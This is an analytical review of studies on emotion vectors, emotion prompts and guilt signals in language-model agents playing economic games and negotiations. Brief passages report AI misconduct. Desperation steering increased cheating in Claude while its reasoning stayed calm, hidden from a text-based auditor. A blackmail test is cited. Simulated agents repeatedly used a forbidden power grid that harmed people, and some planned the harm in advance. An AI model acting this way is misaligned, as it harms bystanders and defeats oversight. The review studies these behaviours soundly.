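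The random vector's low score also suggests that the vector did not push responders towards rejection in general, but it is still possible that any *unpleasant* direction would. To test that, researchers would have to compare emotions with each other in a game where they affect people's behaviour differently. The trust game would work, since according to Lin's list, fear should reduce trust and sadness should leave it unchanged.

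With written reasoning, the random vector's drift exceeds the emotion vectors' by 0.005 to 0.008 in every model, even though the drift itself ranges from 0.13 to 0.39. This is puzzling because the gap would normally vary more if the measurements were independent. It is also unclear how a random vector can have an aligned drift, since no human experiment predicts a random vector's effect. The broad finding is probably still right, but the third decimal place is not very reliable.

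Although an emotion vector can have a mostly unspecific effect on what a model does with money, its effects can be much more specific in other tasks. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding an emotion vector to models that read images made them more likely to name that emotion and, on average, less likely to name the others. Random vectors of the same length did not reproduce this pattern.

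If emotion drives the drift, stronger steering should usually have a larger effect. It did in Llama-3.2-3B, where raising the strength from 0.6 to 1.5 increased the drift magnitude from 0.19 to 0.25 and the aligned drift from 0.05 to 0.09. In Llama-3.2-1B, the drift magnitude grew, but the aligned drift fell from just above zero to just below it. In Gemma-3-4B, the drift magnitude was 0.23 at every strength. Perhaps the weakest steering had already flipped every close choice, or perhaps something besides the vector differed between the steered and neutral runs.

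Steering does at least change the models' behavior reliably. When three Qwen2.5 models chose their words with some randomness, 256 of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and strength still differed significantly from the neutral condition. But these tests compare steering with no steering, so adding a random vector might also produce significant differences.

### Did the models report the intended emotion?

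As a manipulation check, Lin and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5 models to label their current state. The models could choose "neutral" or one of the six emotions, and the researchers used ten wordings of the question and shuffled the labels. They steered one layer at a time and counted the layers where the intended label became more likely than every other. The models have 88 layers between them:

| Emotion | Layers that passed at strength 1 | Most layers at any strength up to 80 |
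|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 29 |
| Happiness | 3 | 29 |
| Sadness | 0 | 19 |
| Fear | 0 | 7 |
| Disgust | 0 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0 | 6 |

Even in the best results, only a third of the layers passed the check. The check mostly failed for fear, disgust and surprise, and no layer passed for fear at any strength up to 10. The games used strengths of at most 1.5, but they steered a third of the layers at once, so the effects could add up. Nobody ran the check under the conditions of the games or on the other model families.

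A vector may be right even if the model's self-report doesn't match it. Martorell and Bianchi found that such ratings follow a model's activations only loosely, so a model could be in a fear-like state and still answer "neutral". But there is little evidence that the fear, disgust and surprise vectors produced those states, so the results for these emotions depend on the researchers having labelled the vectors correctly. Fear and disgust both count towards the ultimatum responder's high score.

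### Reasoning increases the drift

Chain of thought (asking the model to write out its reasoning first) increased the drift magnitude in 18 of the 23 models, although reasoning might be expected to help a model correct for a passing disturbance. In Qwen3's thinking mode, longer reasoning was associated with more emotional words and more changed choices. Lin and colleagues suggest that the bias accumulates because a small early shift affects a sentence, which the model then reads as it continues, so the bias can grow with each step.

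The study's own control, a random vector, suggests a simpler explanation. Chain of thought also increased the drift under the random vector in 19 of 23 models, while it increased the aligned drift under the emotion vectors in only 9. Longer reasoning seems to amplify any disturbance, emotional or not. Once a single word changes, the rest of the argument can change too and lead to a different choice. If that is right, an agent that reasons at length risks becoming erratic rather than angry.

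The researchers then used the words in the written reasoning to train a simple classifier to predict which choices had drifted. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning it ranked a drifted choice above an undrifted one 81% of the time. When the classifier flagged a choice, the model got a second turn to reflect on its answer.

This audit reduced drift magnitude in all five models tested, but only by about 4 to 9%. It fell from 0.283 to 0.264 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.297 to 0.284 in Qwen2.5-3B. Aligned drift hardly changed. The results don't include a control in which randomly chosen answers get a second turn, so the reflection may have helped without the classifier adding anything. An auditor that depends on emotional vocabulary would also miss cases like the one in Claude, where steering towards desperation increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm.

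### Steering towards a trait instead

Steering can have a much larger effect on money games when the vector represents a way of behaving rather than an emotion. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards altruism. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes instructed to put other people first and sometimes to look after itself, and subtracted the average activations of the selfish answers from those of the altruistic ones. In a dictator game with 100 dollars to divide, the unsteered model gave away 15 dollars on average. With the vector added at three times its normal length, it gave away as much as 55 dollars.

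An altruism vector can change choices in the game more easily than an anger vector can. It comes from answers about helping and giving, so it is already close to the choice that the game measures. An anger vector comes from descriptions of upsetting events, and the model still has to connect the anger with turning down money. The success of altruism steering therefore shows that changing activations can control these choices, but it isn't much evidence that emotions do.

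Some of the altruism effect may not come from altruism either. Moderate steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering in that direction made it offer more in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang favour the explanation that the model doesn't represent selfishness as simply the opposite of altruism. Another possible explanation is that strong steering in any direction makes extreme answers less likely, which would move the model from its unsteered offer of 15 dollars towards an even split. Steering with a random vector could have tested this, but they don't report doing so. The wording of the answers did change as expected if the steering affected altruism, with the word "kind" appearing about once per answer under strong positive steering and almost never without it.

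Results with their forgiveness vector show that an agent's tone can be a poor guide to its choices. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the steered answers as more forgiving, but in trust games with a partner who had previously kept everything, the model sent less money as the steering grew stronger. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and offered around 30 dollars as a careful first step. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the partner and considered what it could gain by investing. Steering also made its choices less forgiving in a game where it could pay 5 dollars to take 15 from someone who had taken more than their share.

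Sun and Zhang also built a vector for how generous the model expects *others* to be. It changed the model's predictions about a partner more than the altruism vector did, so the two vectors are at least partly separate. An agent that sends little in a trust game may be selfish or may distrust its partner, and the amount it sends isn't enough to tell which.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke a generosity effect into parts to see which ones mattered. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 2,048 features that differed most between Llama-3.1-8B's activations when it played a generous character and when it played a selfish one. They sorted many of these features by the words they promote. Strategy features promote words such as "zero", "split" and "equal", and sentiment features promote words such as "hate", "sad"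 and "fun".

Swapping the strategy features between the two characters substantially changed how much the model gave away, while swapping the sentiment features had little effect. Sorting the features another way gave a similar result. When the model played the generous character, giving the features linked to step-by-step reasoning the values they had for the selfish character cut its giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with features linked to quick, associative and emotional judgements cut it by 1.0 point, and with a random set of the same size by 0.6.

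This is the most direct evidence that these models' generosity doesn't come from emotional content. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose features that separate generosity from selfishness, and different features may matter when a model is angry.

The generosity vector also changed the model's behavior in games it was not derived from. As the truster in a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. Steering barely changed its answers to three numerical puzzles with no other player, so the vector doesn't simply raise every number. In the ultimatum game, steering towards generosity also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. Steering a model towards fairness can therefore make it reject 2 dollars out of 10 without involving anger, just as some researchers believe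 that people reject unfair offers on principle.

Each of these vectors stays the same whatever the situation, whereas human anger depends on how low the offer is. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train a small change to the part of a model that weighs earlier words against each other, so that the effect of the change depends on the text. They tested it on three sets of writing tasks and on social tasks that included the dictator and ultimatum games of Mozikov and colleagues. It matched or beat strong existing methods in most of the overall comparisons. Anger added in this way could in principle vary with the size of the offer.

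### Do larger models respond in the same way?

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that larger models drift less, but not in every family. The drift magnitude fell from about 0.37 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.20 in the 3-billion-parameter version. It was about 0.07 in InternVL3-8B, the largest model they tested, which showed no aligned drift, and between 0.20 and 0.29 in the two smaller InternVL3 models. In the Qwen3 models, drift hardly changed with size. The researchers didn't scale the emotion vectors to each model's activations, so the larger models may also have drifted less because the vectors were weaker relative to their activations.

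The comparison of steering strengths included one small reasoning model. Its drift magnitude fell from 0.67 to 0.25 as the steering grew stronger, but these figures are of little use because they look like simple fractions calculated from a handful of answers.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) controlled more carefully how much emotion they added to the activations of Qwen3-32B. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents describing AI users who want to help others, and another on documents describing users who exploit others. In trust games over $10, the first copy sent $5.74 on average and the second sent $4.08. The second copy's activations also lay further in the direction of negative emotion, which raised the possibility that something like a bad mood was making it send less.

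To test this, Kumar and colleagues combined vectors for anger, disgust, fear and sadness, subtracted joy, and steered both copies along the resulting vector. They calculated the amount sent from the probabilities that the model gave to every answer from 0 to 10, so they could detect shifts too small to change the final answer. Steering by up to four times the natural difference between the two copies changed the amount sent by at most 13 cents, while the gap to be explained was 1.66 dollars. Negative emotion therefore explains almost none of the distrust.

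Much stronger steering did change the transfers, by about 1.30 dollars for the combined vector. Individual emotions had uneven effects. Strong steering with the anger vector changed the distrustful copy's transfers by up to 1.25 dollars and the trusting copy's by no more than 25 cents. At the highest strength, around 80 times the natural difference, the distrustful copy sent more than the trusting one, and both were less sure of what they had learned about users. No random vector was tested at these strengths, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from emotion.

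Training on emotional text had a clearer effect than near-natural steering. Kumar and colleagues trained another copy of the model on stories of misfortune in which nobody was to blame, such as a late frost that ruins an orchard. This copy sent 2.50 dollars, compared with 3.50 for the original model, although it expected the same amount back. It also gave less when the partner could not return anything, so the training seems to have made it less willing to give money in general without making it more suspicious of people. The manipulation resembles the incidental sadness in the human experiments, but sad people gave more in the dictator game. The result comes from a single training run.

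Larger models can also be steered. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 towards altruism when it responded to offers in an ultimatum game, and towards risk when it chose between lotteries. Across these and two creative tasks, steering often changed behaviour more effectively than a simple persona in the prompt, though its advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Emotion prompts also strongly affect models much larger than those Lin's team steered. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) tested buyers built on five widely used models. Buyers told to be angry closed 0.4% of their negotiations, compared with 15% for buyers without an emotion.

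A prompt can thus have a large effect where a modest push along an emotion vector has almost none. Part of the reason may be that models represent many things they don't use when they choose. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested for this in four models playing 144 simple two-player games. They could read which action the payoffs favoured from the activations of all four, but after they controlled for the payoffs, the strength of that signal predicted the choices of only one model. They could also tell almost perfectly which instruction a model had received, such as to avoid risk or to dislike inequality, but the instructions changed its choices only in some cases.

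The same may be true of anger. Anthropic's blackmail test shows that an emotion vector can change a serious decision in a large model, but that decision had no fixed payoffs and no human baseline. The closest equivalent test in a money game would give a large model the same ultimatum offers under an anger vector, a sadness vector and a random vector. The strength of each vector would be set by how far the model's activations move when it reads an insulting offer.

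## Do models punish unfairness and forgive wrongs as if moved by emotion?

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues had models play the bystander in a third-party punishment game, so that the game would provoke the emotion instead of a researcher choosing it with a prompt or steering vector. The models punished far more than people did and mostly reported stronger emotions. It is much less certain that the emotions caused the punishment.

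### Punishing at almost any price

The study used GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers created 4,068 agents, 1,017 from each model, and compared them with 1,159 people, 142 of whom took part only in a follow-up. In the main experiment, each observer judged 60 splits of 30 points, always between new players. The dictator kept 15 to 20 points, the price ranged from 0 to 9 points, and each combination of split and price appeared once. Observers rated their valence and arousal after seeing each split and again after their decision.

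All four models rated their state after an unfair split more negatively than people did, by 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 48 for DeepSeek-R1 on a scale from −100 to +100. After a fair split, three of the models rated their state more positively than people did, with DeepSeek-V3 about 48 points higher, according to Liu and colleagues. The fourth, GPT-3.5, reported negative emotion even after an even split, so its ratings are a poor guide to what it treats as unfair.

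People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as they had to give up more to punish. The models mostly responded to whether the dictator kept more than half. They became almost certain to punish when the dictator kept 16 of the 30 points instead of 15, and their punishment then stayed about level up to 20 points.

Liu and colleagues compare how often models and people punished by using odds, the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing. The odds for o3-mini were 11.7 times those for people, for GPT-3.5 34.8 times and for DeepSeek-R1 44.9 times. In a case where a person would punish half the time, these figures correspond to punishing about 92%, 97% and 98% of the time. (The paper gives 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, but the coefficient printed next to it works out at about 90 million. This kind of analysis produces such numbers when one group makes the same choice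 almost every time, so DeepSeek-V3 probably punished nearly always.)

The price of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Human participants punished less as the price rose, even though each point was worth only 0.01 yuan and the most expensive punishment cost them less than a tenth of a yuan. For an agent, the price is only a number in the prompt. That may partly explain why it had less effect, though the reasoning models responded to it more than the other two models did.

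### Punishment without a question about feelings

Models often punish unfairness even when nobody mentions emotion. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play six one-shot games, with 100 trials per game. When the model was a bystander, GPT-4o punished in 98 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in 100 trials without reasoning and 81 with it. Reasoning slightly raised bystander punishment in DeepSeek's models, from 95 trials for DeepSeek-V3 to all 100 for DeepSeek-R1.

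The same study included a game where the punisher was the victim. GPT-4o punished in 13 trials as the victim and 98 as a bystander, and o1 punished in 4 as the victim and 59 as a bystander. None of the six OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models punished more often as the victim. If anger drives punishment, victims should punish at least as readily as bystanders, and the simple anger formula predicts that only victims punish. The results are the opposite of the formula's prediction, though the comparison is rough because the two games differ in more than who suffers.

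These results fit better with a fairness rule that bystanders should punish unequal splits. Models could have learned this rule from descriptions of the experiment or from the many stories in which a decent onlooker steps in.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found similarly fixed behaviour in a public goods game with punishment, played by Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Human contributions fall over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet announcing the last round didn't make them defect in it. Teo concludes that the models match a response to the type of game rather than working one out from what happens as they play. An agent of this kind would punish a 16:14 split because it recognises the situation, whatever state it reports.

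### How closely ratings and choices match

Liu and colleagues have three kinds of evidence that emotion matters to the models' decisions. First, among unfair splits, reported valence correlated with punishment after allowing for the price. Second, they trained a program to predict each choice from the split, the price and the two emotion ratings, then measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. Third, they ran an experiment in which they removed the question about emotion.

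The table shows the three together. In the emotion and price columns, a positive score means the factor promoted punishment, and a negative score means it inhibited punishment. The last column, calculated from the study's coefficients, shows how many times higher the odds of punishing were when the observer had to rate its emotions.

| Observer | Correlation of valence with punishment | Emotion score | Price score | Effect of asking, on the odds |
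|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.29 | × 2.0 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.57 | −0.23 | × 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.56 | −0.18 | × 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.44 | −0.09 | × 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.08 | +0.14 | × 170 |

Every model except GPT-3.5 punished more when it reported a worse emotional state, and this link was much stronger than in people. The reasoning models gave emotion the most weight and were also the most sensitive to price. In people, the fairness of the split contributed most to the predictions (34%), followed by price (31%) and valence (21%). In o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, valence contributed most, at 43% and 41% respectively.

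Liu and colleagues compare this to child development, in which children first react in all-or-nothing ways and gradually begin to weigh costs. Four models are a small sample for a developmental trajectory, and their order isn't chronological. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, two months before the version of DeepSeek-V3 that the study treats as less developed.

In a model, a tight link between emotion ratings and choices is also weaker evidence than in a person that emotion drives the choices. A model writes its rating before it chooses, so the rating is part of the text it continues. Language models are trained to continue text consistently, and accepting a split would be inconsistent with having rated it −60. The rating may also record a judgement that the model has already made. If the judgement that a split is unfair and deserves punishment produces both the −60 and the decision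 to punish, the prediction program will wrongly attribute the decision to the emotion rating.

The agents' profiles are another common cause of reported emotion and punishment. Each agent received the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant. One questionnaire measures how much indignation people feel when they witness injustice, and another measures how intense and persistent their emotions are. An agent whose prompt describes a person prone to outrage will probably report more outrage and punish more, so the two would correlate across agents even if the rating had no influence on the choice. Agents without profiles behaved less like people, so some of the resemblance to human emotion comes from the human data in the prompt.

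When punishing was expensive, reported emotion accounted for less of the effect of unfairness on punishment in people, but more of it in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In o3-mini, the estimate tripled between low and high prices. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulated emotion tips the decision when fairness and self-interest conflict. Another possible explanation is that the models punish nearly every unfair split when punishing is cheap, so their emotion ratings can't make much difference until higher prices make their choices vary more.

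### Does asking about emotion cause punishment?

To test for a causal effect, Liu and colleagues ran the same 60 rounds without the emotion ratings. All four models punished more when they had to rate their emotions, and so did people. DeepSeek-V3's odds of punishing rose elevenfold, but a large rise in odds can mean a much smaller rise in how often a model punishes. For example, an elevenfold rise would take a model from punishing 90% of the time to 99%.

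The experiment shows that the question changes the choice. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the models' decisions may pass through "an intermediate emotional state". Contrary to their argument, the experiment doesn't rule out patterns inherited from training text as an explanation, because the question adds to the text the model is continuing. In human writing, people often act on their feelings just after describing how upset they are, so a model that follows this pattern will punish more.

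The question may also simply draw attention to the unfairness. To rate its reaction to a 16:14 split, a model has to consider what is wrong with the split, which it might otherwise overlook. The results fit this explanation rather well. Asking had the smallest effect on o3-mini, whose ratings best matched its choices, and by far the largest on GPT-3.5, whose ratings hardly predicted its choices. If the question worked by calling up an emotion that then drove the choice, the order of the models should have been exactly the reverse. With only four models this could be a coincidence, but it counts somewhat against the emotional explanation.

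As a control, the researchers had 66 people solve simple sums and click on the answer in a grid like the one used for rating emotions. Solving sums did not change how much people punished, whereas rating emotions increased punishment. The test comparing the groups treats 1,420 decisions as independent, although each of 142 people made ten of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.0004 suggests. A diagram of the agents' prompts includes an arithmetic version, but the paper reports arithmetic results only for people. Models need this control too, because Martorell and Bianchi found that even an unrelated question can shift a model's activations.

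An arithmetic task would rule out the interruption as the cause, but not the attention to unfairness. To test the latter, another group of agents could rate how unequal the split is, on the same scale and with no mention of emotion. If they punished just as much as the agents asked about emotion, emotion would not be needed to explain the punishment.

An earlier study of the same game, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had no such comparison. It ran 104 agent profiles on five models and compared them with 54 people. The two studies share two authors, so they aren't independent. Agents and people both reported more negative and more agitated states when they punished. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the flattest ratings and rarely punished, while DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits almost regardless of the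 cost.

The agents in that study wrote their emotion before the choice, the choice itself, and their emotion afterwards in a single line. The sample line in their instructions contained "choice = 1", the code for punishing. The instructions also said that a 15:15 split may be fair and that other splits are "not absolutely fair". A model that punishes at 16:14 after reading this may just be applying the definition it was given.

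How much models punish compared with people also depends on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues found that people punished about as often as the GPT models, including GPT-3.5, but in the larger study GPT-3.5's odds of punishing were about 35 times the human odds. Still, in both studies, most models seem to punish unequal splits when they act as bystanders.

### What agents do after they apologise

Punishment can start a conflict or keep one going. To end it, one side usually has to make amends and the other has to accept them. Among people, guilt encourages offenders to make amends.

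In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested apologies between agents built on four commercial models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. In the standard version, each agent got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

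The researchers told the agents how the round that called for an apology had ended, rather than having them play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in up to 30 words, and picked a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. Each agent read what the other had written before choosing to cooperate or defect. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, and the researchers collected 8,640 of these exchanges. They neither induced nor measured an emotion, so an apology here is at most a display of emotion.

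GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude apologised more selectively, and its decision depended on earlier apologies. After a round in which it alone had defected, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised the previous time, but 23% of the time if only Claude had. Mistral apologised both when it had exploited the other agent and when it had been exploited. When the agents had no information about earlier rounds, it apologised in every trial of either kind.

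The table shows what followed when an agent had exploited its partner and then apologised, without any offer of compensation:

| Model | Offender cooperates next | Wronged partner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Only Claude's results allow a useful comparison with offenders who didn't apologise. Those offenders cooperated 41% of the time and their partners 46%, so for Claude an apology was a fairly good sign that both sides would return to cooperating. For Mistral, an apology could mean less cooperation. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not.

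Gemini's offenders almost always cooperated after apologizing, but more than half of their partners defected anyway. This looks like revenge, though a partner with no grudge might also defect if it considered only the next round, because defecting against an agent that is about to cooperate brings a penalty of 0 instead of 2.

An agent's stated reason for its decision predicted whether the pair would cooperate next no better than the apology did. When Claude had exploited its partner and chose "repair trust" as its reason, both agents cooperated next about 74% of the time. In Mistral pairs, the same reason after the same offence was followed by mutual cooperation about 23% of the time and mutual defection about 49% of the time.

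### Paying for the apology

Talk costs nothing, so in a second experiment an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. Agents never paid after a round in which they had cooperated. After a round in which they alone had defected, they often did, as the figures from 30 trials per model show:

| Model | Trials with payment | Average points paid | Offender then cooperates | Partner then cooperates | Both cooperate |
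|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

(The last four columns cover only the trials with a payment.)

The Gemini trials provide the best evidence that payment can win forgiveness. Offenders cooperated in all 30 trials, whether or not they paid, so any difference in cooperation came from their partners. All 8 partners who received compensation cooperated, compared with 4 of the 22 who received only words. If payment had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Gemini's average payment of 5 points leaves both sides with 5 points, and one Gemini agent described the payment as sharing the penalty equally.

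Even so, the offenders chose whether to pay. The experiment used three sets of penalties, and a set that encouraged offenders to pay might also have encouraged partners to cooperate. Randomly assigning some partners to receive a payment would settle this. The payments were also a smaller sacrifice than they appear, because the experiment ended after the next choice and never added up the scores.

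In the other two models, payment did not reliably restore cooperation. Both Claude agents cooperated in 3 of the 14 trials with a payment and in 9 of the 16 with only an apology. Mistral agents paid every time, but their partners almost never forgave them. Exploited Mistral agents defected in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. These differences between models in willingness to forgive are larger than any effect of compensation within Claude or Mistral.

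Some of the broken promises may be mistakes. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and some agents mixed them up. In one trial, Claude proposed that both play Option A to "avoid mutual losses", accepted two penalty points as a goodwill gesture, and then defected, as did its partner. Claude did what it had said it would do, but it had misunderstood which option was cooperative. After being exploited, Mistral encouraged both sides to choose Option A in all 30 of its explanations. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore avoid calling the mismatches deception. A short quiz on the penalties before the game would help to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from confusion about the options.

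### Text signals of guilt and satisfaction

An apology may or may not come from anything like guilt. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) introduced guilt themselves by adding a sentence to an agent's prompt after it had done something wrong.

Four agents built on the same model had to survive for 13 turns, using up power each turn. In the hardest setting, each started with 10 units and needed 12.5. A shared battery held another 10 units, exactly enough for all four if each took 2.5. Agents could also take 10 units at a time from a power grid, but they were told in their instructions that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden and directly harmed people. They could talk, invite each other to a meeting table, and transfer power there.

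By default, most of the 11 models tested almost never shared power, and several used the grid heavily. Mohammadi and Yavari gave two of the worst-behaved models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-2.5-72B, two signals. Using the grid raised a guilt level, which the researchers labelled cortisol after the stress hormone. While this level was high, for about three turns, the prompt included a first-person message expressing strong guilt and a wish to correct the mistake. Transferring power, receiving it, or just being at the meeting table raised a satisfaction level, which produced a similar message about feeling connected to the group.

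The table gives per-run averages over ten runs in the hardest setting. In the "memory" condition, agents also kept a written record of each offence and the guilt that followed. In the last condition, agents read in their initial instructions that using the grid would make them feel guilty, and they received no signals during play.

| Condition | Gemini: uses of the grid | Gemini: transfers | Qwen: uses of the grid | Qwen: transfers |
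|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 36.0 | 0 | 31.3 | 0 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 0 | 20.3 | 0 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Both signals | 8.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Both signals and memory | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Guilt described in advance | 8.5 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 1.9 |

The guilt signal changed the agents' actions as well as their words. On its own, it cut grid use by more than 70% in both models, while the satisfaction signal alone had little effect on Gemini.

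But agents gave up very little by stopping. One use of the grid takes an agent from 10 units to 20, and it needs only 12.5 to survive. Without signals, each Gemini agent used the grid about nine times. With both signals and memory, the four Qwen agents used it 3.9 times between them, or about once each. So the guilt text mostly prevented harm that didn't benefit the agent. This simulation can't show whether the guilt text would also deter an agent that needed a second offence to survive.

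It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from guilt. The message includes an "impulse to rectify my mistake", which is close to an instruction. A plain reminder after each offence, such as "You used the forbidden grid and harmed people", might have worked as well, but the study didn't include one.

The evidence for restored cooperation is much weaker than the headline figures suggest, because those figures mostly count messages and invitations. Mohammadi and Yavari report that Gemini's cooperation score rose by more than 1,000%, from 0.2 to 10.94. Messages and invitations account for 10.90 of that, and the remaining 0.04 is the rate of actual transfers. For Qwen, messages and invitations account for 16.20 of 16.21. The agents did begin to transfer power, but with both signals Qwen agents did so less than once per run. One Gemini agent wrote of "immense guilt" and tried to give power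 to another, but the transfer failed because they weren't at the meeting table.

Mohammadi and Yavari also argue that the signals work far better than describing guilt in advance. The results for Qwen in the hardest setting support this, but in the easiest setting, where agents started with plenty of power, both models used the grid less when guilt was described in advance than when they got the two signals without memory. Adding memory gave the lowest grid use in five of the six combinations of model and setting, so the lasting record of the offence may matter more than the passing signal.

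In all six combinations, describing guilt in advance also produced more transfers than the two signals did. In the easiest setting, Qwen agents made 19.4 transfers per run with the description and 1.0 with the signals. This may be because some agents, knowing that guilt would follow, planned in their reasoning to use the grid first and make up for it afterwards by giving power to another agent. The researchers call this "transactional morality", but the agents gave the power to each other, so the people on the grid got nothing back. When power was scarce, Qwen agents who could plan for their guilt used the grid three times as often as those who learned of it only after the offence.

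## Does one agent's displayed emotion win concessions or cooperation from another?

When two agents bargain, an emotion on one side can influence the other only through a message, a picture of a face or a change in the offers. An agent that receives an apology from a partner that exploited it, for example, sees the apology but not the state behind it. Among people, displayed anger can win concessions from an opponent who needs the deal. To find out whether displays work on agents, researchers have to separate the effect of the display from the effect of the displaying agent's state.

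The effect of displayed emotion is hard to separate from the effect of the offers that come with it. A buyer told that it feels angry may write angrier messages, but it may also offer less money, and if the price then falls, the seller could be reacting to either. The clean test is to fix the moves in advance and vary only the display, as de Melo and colleagues did with faces in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The negotiation studies let the agents choose their own offers, so they test the combined effect of messages and offers.

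### Evolving a buyer's emotions

In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for the sequence of emotions that gets a buyer the best deal. They used 20 listings from a collection of Craigslist negotiations. The listings ranged from furniture to rented homes and were priced from $50 to $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, which gives nine pairings. GPT-4.1 judged from each conversation whether the two sides had reached a deal.

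The buyer can be in one of seven states: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. Its emotional policy is a 7 × 7 table of probabilities, where *P*ᵢⱼ is the chance that emotion *j* follows emotion *i*. If the entry for sadness followed by anger is 0.6, a sad buyer has a 60% chance of turning angry in its next message. The software draws the next emotion from the table and adds a sentence such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt.

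An evolutionary algorithm then improves the table:

1. Create 20 policies with random sequences of emotions.
2. Let each policy negotiate, and score the result.
3. Keep the best quarter unchanged.
4. Make new policies by cutting two parents' sequences at a random point and joining the pieces (crossover), then replacing some emotions at random (mutation).
5. Count how often each emotion follows each other one in the new sequences, and move the table towards those counts.

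Long and colleagues ran this for five generations. The score is zero without a deal and otherwise proportional to

savings / (1 + log(number of turns))

With natural logarithms, savings of 0.4 score 0.14 after 6 turns and 0.11 after 12. A quick deal therefore scores higher than a slow one at the same price, and a breakdown scores lowest.

In step 5, the new table is 70% the old one and 30% the new counts. Suppose another emotion follows anger ten times in the sequences, and six of those times it is sadness. After a small correction for rare pairs, the counts give (6 + 0.1)/(10 + 0.7) = 0.57. If the old entry was 1/7, the new one is 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 0.57, or about 0.27.

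The researchers compared evolved buyers with two baselines: buyers that had no emotional prompt, and buyers that kept one emotion throughout. They report that evolved buyers saved the most in all nine pairings, closed nearly 100% of their deals and needed fewer turns. The text gives no figures for these gaps, but it does for the effect of evolution itself:

| Generations | Buyer savings | Deals reached | Turns |
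|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

(The paper defines savings both as a share of the asking price and as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost. In the sample deals, buyers got between 0 and 21% off the asking price, so the second definition is the likelier one here.)

Buyers with one fixed emotion also did better in some pairings than buyers with none, but the useful emotion depended on the seller's model. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust and hardly reacted to sadness or fear. DeepSeek conceded more to sadness and fear. Gemini barely reacted to any fixed emotion. Buyers with pleasant emotions closed more deals, while buyers with unpleasant ones sometimes got a better price at a higher risk of breakdown. That fits *Deal Me Maybe*, where buyers told to be angry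 closed almost no deals.

### Tears or a low opening offer?

It is unclear how much of the buyers' success comes from emotion. Long and colleagues evolved each policy against a particular opponent and then tested it against the same opponent, so the gains may not carry over to a new one. They also report no baseline in which the same algorithm evolves something other than emotions, such as seven styles from formal to chatty. Five generations of trial and error might improve the buyers' haggling with any set of labels.

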